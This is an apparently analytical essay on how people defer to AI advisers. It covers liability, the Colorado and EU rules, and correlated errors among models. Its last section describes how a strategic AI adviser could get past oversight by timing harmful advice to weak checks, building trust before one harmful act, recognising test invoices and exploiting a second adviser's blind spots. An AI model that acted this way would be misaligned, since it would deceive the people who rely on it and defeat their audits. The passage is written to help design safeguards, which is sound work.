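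Deterrence is easy to count twice when estimating the residual benefit. If fear of a lawsuit makes a clerk check more, she defers less often, and the value of her refusals already includes that gain. If she still defers 100% of the time, the threat hasn't deterred her, but it may lead her employer to hold payments for longer or appoint a second person who can stop them. Compensation moves the loss to somebody else without reducing the total, and disclosure mostly helps in later cases.

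### When a check is worth its cost

An accountant in the United States pays her clients' invoices on an AI model's advice. If she sends $50,000 to a fraudster, the client bears the loss unless it sues her and wins. Checking a recommendation pays for her if the check costs less than:

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (chance a court holds her liable) × (loss)

If these are 1%, 50%, 10% and $50,000, a check is worth $25 to her. It takes ten minutes and costs her $20, so she does it. Then the model improves until only 0.1% of its advice is wrong. The check is now worth only $2.50, so she stops checking.

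Better advisers therefore weaken the incentive to check. Whether the clients end up worse off depends on how much better the adviser becomes:

| Advice that is wrong | Value of a check to the accountant | Does she check? | Average loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25.00 | Yes | $250 |
| 0.7% | $17.50 | No | $350 |
| 0.1% | $2.50 | No | $50 |

A small improvement in the model's error rate, from 1% to 0.7%, harms clients because the accountant stops checking. She had been catching half of the errors, so the rate after her checks was 0.5%, and it is now 0.7%. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, clients lose much less than they did at the start, even though nobody checks.

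They would lose even less if she kept checking. At 0.1%, a check saves $25 on average, more than its cost, but she expects to bear only a tenth of the loss. In theory a court could correct this by making her pay ten times the loss whenever a client wins. But few accountants could pay $500,000, and a penalty larger than what a person owns adds little to the threat. Liability insurance weakens the threat further, unless the insurer charges careless accountants more.

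She can partly solve this by checking selectively. If all the wrong advice concerns the 5% of invoices with a new account number, an overall error rate of 0.1% means that 2% of the advice on those invoices is wrong. Checking one of them is then worth $50 to her, so fear of a lawsuit is enough to make her do it. But no penalty makes a check worthwhile if she can't recognise the error. For example, a doctor who can't tell whether an AI has misread a scan may respond to the threat of a lawsuit by writing longer notes.

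In the payment office, unlike in the accountant's practice, errors cost the company its own money, so it has a strong reason to prevent them even without legal liability. Liability matters more when the loss falls on an outsider, such as a patient or a job applicant.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

The best-known test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directions. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than those who weren't. They made fewer errors of omission as well as commission, so accountability can reduce harms that the deference rate doesn't measure.

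*Automation Bias* (1998), an earlier simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. One more reminder may do little for people who already work under a licence and a chain of command.

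In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own view. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to adopt that view. A doctor who believes her hospital trusts the AI can most easily satisfy the hospital by agreeing with the AI.

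A small later experiment also supports this. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results that were sometimes wrong. They followed the wrong results somewhat more often when they believed the hospital would keep the AI results in the patient's file than when they believed it would delete them. Six readers provide only weak evidence, but the finding suggests that a record can make people defer to AI more if they fear having to explain a disagreement.

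None of these experiments exposed anyone to a lawsuit, and neither did the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which ten-cent stakes barely restored people's willingness to say "I don't know". Evidence about real penalties has to come from outside these studies, and court cases provide a good deal of it.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a lawyer in New York, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It supplied six cases that did not exist. When he asked whether they were real, it replied that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them.

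Courts have imposed heavier penalties since then. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. Two months earlier, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama had removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier examples.

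The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Some of the people in those cases had no lawyer, so they lacked the training to check a citation and had no law licence at risk.

Invented citations should be easy to deter. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, the search will almost always expose a fake, and an opponent has a strong reason to look too. In the accountant's calculation, the chances of finding the error and of having to answer for it are both high. Lawyers still file such citations, which suggests that many of them never make the calculation or think the chance of an error is close to zero.

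But the count doesn't show that deterrence fails in general, because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many lawyers caught a fake citation and deleted it. More filings with fake cases could just mean that more lawyers use AI.

### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

A doctor who checks the AI's advice and rejects it takes a legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which a patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve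 people's judgment of the doctor.

One story in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) described a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The figure rose to about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. It was about 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too.

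So a radiologist who wants to avoid blame has a reason to agree with the AI even when she has doubts. Jurors may partly excuse her if she and the AI are both wrong, and may blame her more if she alone is wrong. The participants read short stories online, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, the results count against the assumption that more liability always means less deference. The accountant's calculation left out the risk of being blamed for disagreeing, because refusing was always safe in that example.

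### What the law asks of a human decision

In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a machine's advice can itself be a decision under EU data protection law, which limits decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person whose loan application a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied a score. The court held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

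The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Because lenders deferred to the score so heavily, the law treated SCHUFA, the adviser, as the one making the decision. The judges were also worried that if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, the applicant could not have made SCHUFA explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling gives no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on the score, so a lender that departs from it in one case out of five can't be sure whether the score still counts as the decision.

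Under American law, whether medical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on what it allows a doctor to do. Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about a patient. It must also let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

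The revised guidance is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption depends on doctors being able to check the advice, but none of the four conditions measures whether they do, so software could qualify even if every doctor who used it accepted every recommendation.

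Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The awareness requirement is weak, because people can know about automation bias and still have it. An inspector can more easily verify that an overseer has authority and that a second person checked the match. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging rules, and they do not themselves entitle an injured person to compensation.

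### Colorado's presumption

The US state of Colorado has instead put the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the advice. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, covers technology that an organisation uses "to materially influence a consequential decision", for example about a job, a loan or a home. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), it replaced an earlier act that never took effect, and dropped that act's duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the new act has no general exception for tools whose output a human reviews.

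The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main ones. Rule 6.2 presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer who wants to rebut the presumption needs evidence about the person who decided. The rules list several kinds:

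- She independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

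This is close to a legal test for deference. It requires the conditions that make independent judgement possible and some sign that the judgement took place. But the items are not equally good evidence. An employer can document time, authority and expertise for a manager who follows every score. A decision inconsistent with the score shows that she sometimes rejects the advice, but that advice may have been good, and an employer could collect a few overrides just to have them on file. Comparing her decisions with later outcomes would reveal more.

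In the October draft, according to the National Law Review, the presumption applied if the decision-maker saw the output and her decision matched it. Under the adopted wording, which Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough, and a decision that departs from it counts as evidence for the employer. That seems the better rule, because advice can influence a decision without determining it. A manager who sees a score of 20 out of 100 may still interview the candidate but listen for faults.

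An employer can't escape the law by hiding the scores from the manager and letting the software shorten the list. The adopted rules also count output that filters or narrows the information a decision-maker considers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers*, 2026). If a tool ranks several hundred applicants and the manager mainly interviews those at the top, the tool may have materially influenced the outcome for the rest too. The manager never had the chance to judge those applicants, so this resembles an error of omission more than a failure to refuse bad advice.

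California's rules, which businesses must also follow from 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a tool falls outside these rules only when a manager knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, by contrast, the rules apply if the manager has seen the score, unless the business can prove that they don't.

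### What a rejected applicant can demand

Failing to rebut the presumption doesn't make a Colorado employer liable for a bad decision. It means that the tool is covered, and the employer then owes the applicant certain information and a chance of review. Staney gives the deadlines from the adopted rules:

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm that it has received a request for human review | 10 days |
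| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Tell a rejected applicant what part the tool played | 30 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

AI may not assist in the review. Jones Walker notes that the reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, and must not defer to the system's output. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data, but not the tool's opinions, predictions or scores.

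Keeping AI out of the review prevents the employer from consulting the same AI twice, although the AI's advice can still influence the reviewer through the first manager's conclusion. The employer also has to provide a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Even a successful review may come too late, because after 45 days somebody else may have the job.

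The law does more to force disclosure than to compensate anyone. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it gives individuals no new right to sue. The National Law Review reports that until 2030 the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the information in the notices might help them.

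The act also has limited reach. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, the department said in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, so a Colorado agency that treated families as the Dutch tax authority did would owe them nothing under it. Healthcare organisations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA are generally exempt as well.

In early December 2026 it was still unclear when enforcement would begin. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the adopted rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and would become final twenty days after publication. Elon Musk's company xAI had also challenged the act in federal court. It had 28 days from the rules' adoption, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act, though Moore & Van Allen note that it might not. If it did, the attorney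 general could not enforce the act until 14 days after the court ruled on the request.

Business groups have objected for other reasons. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the October draft's presumption should be narrowed to match the statute and that businesses should have at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that the promise was not binding and that nobody had defined those words. The rules do burden businesses, since an employer that buys a ranking tool to save time must either give some of that time back to its managers or accept the duties that come with the tool.

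### The person who takes the blame

The most serious objection to relying on a liable person is that she may have had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the human nearest to an automated system may protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. For example, a clerk with three hundred invoices, two minutes for each and a manager who questions every refusal can't do much about a bad recommendation, but she may still be blamed for the payment because her name is on it.

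Blaming the clerk can also make the system more dangerous. If the company can dismiss a clerk after each fraud, it has less reason to ask why the model keeps recommending false accounts. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agencies and companies that chose them. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate and that any human oversight works.

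The law can, however, attach duties to whoever has control. The clerk controls whether she opens the supplier file. Her manager controls how many invoices she gets and whether a refusal counts against her. The company controls which model it buys and how long it holds payments, and the developer controls how the model works and what it tells buyers about its faults. If a fraud succeeds because the clerk had only two minutes to check the invoice, the manager and the company were in a better position to prevent it than she was.

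Parts of existing law already work this way. The SCHUFA ruling extended beyond the lender to the agency that produced the score. In Colorado, an employer has to prove that its manager had time, authority and expertise, so a manager's lack of them is evidence against the employer. According to the National Law Review, a vendor contract cannot shift responsibility for an employer's own discrimination. Under the October draft, an employer that hires from a staffing firm's AI-generated shortlist also keeps its duties under the act.

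Dividing responsibility lets each party blame the others. The company may say that the developer hid a fault, and the developer may say that the company ignored its instructions. An injured person without access to their records can't tell who is right. A court could let her recover the whole loss from the company, which could then claim a share from the developer. She would be compensated without waiting for the court to decide who controlled what, and the company would have a strong reason to demand the developer's records.

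Once the law assigns duties to whoever has control, however, having a person carry out the advice adds less legal protection. The company that chose the model can pay compensation and produce records whether a clerk or the model itself instructed the bank, and the operator of a system that acts on its own can be liable in the same way. A clerk can also testify about what she saw and what her manager told her. Her testimony can matter a great deal, as the Dutch officials showed, but she may be reluctant to give it if she expects to take the blame.

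## Consulting several independent advisers

A second AI adviser can expose a wrong recommendation before the clerk acts on it, even if she would not have doubted the first adviser. It doesn't help when both advisers make the same mistake. Language models often make the same mistakes, so following the majority of several models improves decisions less than one might expect. Holding the payment whenever the models disagree works better, provided somebody then checks the invoice another way.

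### Following the majority or stopping

Suppose the payment office asks three models whether to pay the €48,000 invoice. It could follow whichever answer at least two of them give, or it could hold the invoice unless all three agree. The clerk can apply either rule without judging the advice, because she only has to count the answers or notice whether they differ. Software can do both for her.

A majority vote approves a bad invoice if two of the three models are mistaken, while a rule of stopping on disagreement approves one only if all three are. But stopping on disagreement also holds up some genuine invoices, because one mistaken model is enough to stop a payment that the other two rightly approved.

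### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet set out his jury theorem, which concerns votes between two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Errors are independent if one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

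Suppose three models each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse". If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

In practice, some invoices are harder to judge than others. A clumsy forgery might fool no model, while a good one might fool each of them 60% of the time. For the good forgery, the theorem works in reverse, and taking a majority vote raises the error rate from 60% to 65%. Such differences in difficulty produce correlated error, which means that several advisers tend to be wrong on the same cases, often with the same wrong answer.

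A standard way to calculate the effect is the beta-binomial model. It gives each case its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, and assumes that the advisers err independently at that level of difficulty. With an average error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between any two advisers' errors, the steps are:

1. The first model is wrong 10% of the time.
2. When the first is wrong, the case is probably a hard one, so the second is wrong 55% of the time.
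3. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 70% of the time.

All three models are therefore wrong in 10% × 55% × 70% = 3.85% of cases. Each pair is wrong while the third model is right in 10% × 55% × 30% = 1.65% of cases, or 4.95% across the three possible pairs. In total, the majority is wrong in 3.85% + 4.95% = 8.8% of cases.

| Correlation between errors | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong | Models disagree |
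|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 (they always err together) | 10% | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, voting removes only about an eighth of a single model's errors. Stopping on disagreement prevents more than 60% of those errors, but the office has to hold 13.5% of its invoices.

An error rate of 10% would be poor for a payment office. If the office used two models that were each wrong on 1% of invoices, again with a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about three of the week's three hundred invoices. Checking those by phone would catch about half of the first model's mistakes, even if the clerk otherwise deferred completely.

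All these figures assume that each question has only two possible answers, so two mistaken models always agree. If the office asks which account number to pay, two mistaken models may name different accounts, and their disagreement reveals the error. For such questions, it also matters how often mistaken models give the same wrong answer.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. They used answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the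 time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company matched more often, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. Accurate models also tended to match more often, whoever made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

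These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that includes it. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5, the same as the correlation in the middle row of the table. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave each option.

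Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Two models that tend to make the same mistakes can be as safe as two that make mistakes independently, if each is wrong less often. Two independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong in 1% of cases. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, are both wrong in about 0.9% of cases, and they disagree far less often. The second pair is at least as safe, but nearly all of its safety comes from the accuracy of either model alone, and consulting the other adds little.

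Newer work also finds strong correlation. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items, such as factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems and computer programs. Every model judged every item four times. For openly available models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

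That figure describes hidden scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the yes-or-no votes, so it can't be used directly in the table. For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between their errors. Under Li and Hai's assumptions, a majority of three such models would be wrong about 7.3% of the time, and all three would be wrong about 2.2% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of models, the majority would be wrong about 4.9% of the time.

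Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Li and Hai asked the same model again with some randomness in its answers, the typical correlation was close to 1, and the majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer.

A common formula converts correlation into an effective number of advisers. If *n* advisers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent advisers:

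*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. If the correlation is *ρ*, the formula gives a limit of 1/*ρ* independent advisers, however many an office adds. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, whose agreement can look like more evidence than it is.

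Stopping when advisers disagree can still work where majority voting fails, as a test of 15 models on Colombian law suggests. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models that shared a mistake could outvote the best single model, so the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while that model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an office that accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted a wrong one on at most 1.6% of questions, compared with 15.7% under majority voting. It would also have held back every question on which even one of the 15 models disagreed, so a small panel of good models would probably be more practical.

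### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some shared mistakes come from how developers build their models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, points out that companies train on overlapping public text, adapt their models from common base models, and test them on the same benchmarks. It describes nine models from several companies that made broadly the same coding errors.

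Two advisers built on the same base model can be nearly identical. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also read images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice called distillation, and the new model can learn the old one's mistakes.

Two models with nothing in common can still make the same mistake if the question misleads them both. If the fraudster's invoice looks perfect and neither model has the supplier file, both will probably approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about programs, which every model on a panel may judge against the same faulty specification. Different evidence might solve this problem, as it did in NORAD's false alarm of 1979, but a model from a different developer would not. For example, the payment office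 could show one model the invoice and have another look up the account in the signed contract.

### What people do with a second opinion

Psychologists have long studied advice-taking using the judge-adviser system, in which a "judge" receives advice and then makes the final decision. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reviews this research and reports that judges use good advice more than bad but give too little weight to advice that is far from their own opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) adds that people prefer choosing between opinions to averaging them, though their choices are rarely better than a simple average. People also respond to group pressure. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, participants went along with an obviously wrong answer in 37% of the trials in which everyone else in the room gave it.

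People often don't ask for a second opinion about AI advice. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. They could click a button to see another person's judgement, but only 34% to 39% ever did. Those who did were slightly more likely to click when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

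A little extra effort can also deter people from getting a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts with advice from a workplace AI. In some rounds, participants could also get advice from a personal AI by typing a short code within eight or ten seconds. Some did not try, and others tried but failed. When both recommendations appeared automatically, participants gave weight to each and about a third of the total weight to their own first estimate. An office that wants the clerk to have a second opinion should therefore provide it automatically.

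In another experiment, Lu and colleagues showed participants a second opinion with every film review. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, participants followed about 12 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected about six percentage points more of its right ones. If these effects stayed the same, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. The payment office's models should be right far more often than that.

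Lu and colleagues then told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI, and this made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the first AI. But people had written all the second opinions. Real AI advisers would be more likely than people to share the first AI's mistakes, so they might contradict it less often when it was wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba used several AI advisers, simple prediction programs that were each right 70% of the time. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made each prediction, saw the advice and could then change their answer. In two of the three tasks, participants with three advisers were more accurate than those with one. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

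How often participants gave up a right answer for the majority's wrong one depended on whether the three advisers were unanimous:

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting adviser roughly halved the rate at which people accepted wrong advice, but it also made them less willing to accept the majority's advice when it was correct. In the income task, for example, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% of the time when they were split. When five advisers split three to two, participants became less confident, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

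*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern after splitting one AI's advice by the type of data behind it. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them.

These results are discouraging if the clerk has to decide which of two models is right. Without feedback, she may rely on the worse model as readily as on the better one. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did so, even though they rated the better advisers somewhat higher. She may also examine a model's reasoning less closely when she agrees with its conclusion, a tendency for which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence. The evidence is less clear on whether people favour the first adviser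 they hear, because Tsuchiya and Baba measured only whether participants followed the majority.

However, participants in the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba had to choose one of two answers and could not put a case aside until they knew more. The clerk can set a case aside when the models disagree, so she can benefit from the disagreement without working out which model is right.

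### Keeping the advisers independent

Choosing models from different developers is a sensible start, but it does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, while Li and Hai found no clear effect of a shared model family after controlling for accuracy and type of task. In an experiment reviewed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, combining different models improved reliability by less than half of what independent errors would predict. The paper concludes that users should measure how correlated their models' errors are, and measure again whenever a developer updates one.

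The payment office could do this with canaries, by giving both models a set of invoices that it knows to be false. If the first model approves 40 of them and the second approves 20 of those 40, the second catches half of the first one's mistakes. The result applies only to the kinds of fraud in the set, so the office should include well-made forgeries as well as clumsy ones.

The models should also answer separately. If the second model sees the first one's answer, it is marking that answer instead of working out its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice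 version of the test.

The wording of the question matters too. If the office asks both models to confirm that an account number is correct, it suggests the same answer to both. It could instead ask each model to find the supplier's account number, and have software compare the two numbers. Questioning the models separately protects against their mistakes, but strategic advisers might still coordinate their answers.

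### What to do when the advisers disagree

An office should decide in advance how many models must approve an action, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A wrong payment may cost €48,000, while a phone call can resolve a wrongly held invoice, so the office should require every model to approve a payment. A hospital might instead order a cheap test for a dangerous infection if even one model recommends it.

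Li and Hai tested this approach on items they had not used to choose the rules. Choosing the required number of votes based on the losses from errors reduced total losses by about 13% compared with always following the majority. Also accounting for correlation increased the reduction to about 16%. An office can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring the correlation precisely.

If an office follows the majority, it should avoid counting near-copies of a model as separate votes. Three models built on the same base model could share a mistake and outvote two others. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, proposes giving each family of models one vote.

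Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it looks if the models tend to miss the same bad cases. Li and Hai show that it can even be a warning sign when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For a large payment to a new account, the office should phone the supplier even if every model approves.

Finally, the person who settles a disagreement needs evidence from outside the models. If the clerk goes with the model she usually trusts, the hold helps as little as a warning does when she asks the same adviser whether to stop. If the rule instead requires her to phone the supplier, she can stop the false payment without deciding which model to believe.

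## When the AI adviser has aims of its own

A mistaken adviser makes some of its errors where people can catch or reverse them, such as on an invoice from a supplier whose account number the clerk knows by heart, or on a payment that the bank can recall. A strategic adviser can save its bad advice for cases where the protections are weakest. Suppose the clerk accepts 10% of false invoices from suppliers she knows and 95% of those from new suppliers, and the two kinds are equally common. Her deference rate is about 53% if the adviser's errors are spread evenly across both kinds, but 95% if a strategic adviser can tell them apart and gives bad advice only on new suppliers.

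An AI needs no malice or feelings to choose its advice in this way.

### How intent weakens each protection

A strategic adviser could shorten the delay before a payment by calling the payment urgent, so the office should take the due date from the contract. Without changing the delay, the adviser could also choose a case in which warnings are rare. A three-day wait has a 26% chance of bringing a warning about a supplier if such warnings arrive every ten days on average, but only a 3% chance if they arrive every hundred days.

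An adviser with its own aims would also favour steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment to a bank that ignores recall requests. The company would then lose more, but so would one whose software paid directly, so this alone does not reduce the clerk's advantage, which depends on somebody cancelling the payment before the money leaves. Unlike a mistaken model, a strategic one has a reason to explain away any warning the clerk shows it. *Tools versus agents* adds that most plans work better if the AI supervises them, so a capable planner would give high rankings to plans that keep bringing people back for more advice. A company following such a plan would consult the adviser at each point where the company might otherwise have stopped.

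The adviser's track record loses the most value as evidence of safety, because random audits work best on errors that recur. Checking 299 cases is usually enough to expose an error rate of 1%. But a strategic adviser might give 999 sound recommendations, which earn people's trust, and one harmful one. A random audit of 299 of those 1,000 recommendations has only a 30% chance of including the harmful one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 950.

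She can do better by checking every high-stakes case. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations could cause serious harm. If she checks all 50, she is certain to examine the harmful one, but she exposes it only if she recognises the harm:

| Audit | Cases checked | Chance of exposing it if she recognises all harm | Chance if she misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 299 | 30% | 6% |
| Every high-stakes case | 50 | 100% | 20% |

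The targeted audit takes a sixth of the work and is more than three times as likely to succeed. It needs a list of high-stakes cases drawn up by someone other than the adviser, because the adviser's own list might omit the harmful recommendation. The audit also has to happen before anyone acts on the advice. A later audit protects the company only from similar errors in future, and an adviser that waited for one decisive case may not plan another. Canaries are also less reliable, because an adviser that recognises a test invoice can answer it correctly.

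A court can hold the clerk, the company or the developer liable, but not the AI adviser, which has no money or licence to lose. The developer could withdraw the model, but that deters a strategic adviser only if its aim depends on people continuing to use it. Liability still gives the humans a reason to be careful, but they can act only on what they know. The accountant who checks her clients' payments can't tell an adviser that deliberately gives one harmful recommendation in a thousand from one that makes a mistake equally often, so checking is still not worth it for her.

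A second adviser, even an entirely honest one, also helps less when the first has aims of its own. Suppose the second wrongly approves one false invoice in ten. If the first is merely mistaken and its errors are independent, the second catches nine in ten of the false invoices that the first approves. If the first is strategic and can predict the second's mistakes, it rejects the nine that the second would reject and recommends paying the tenth. The two then agree on all ten invoices, so both look reliable to the office.

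### How persuasive an AI adviser can be

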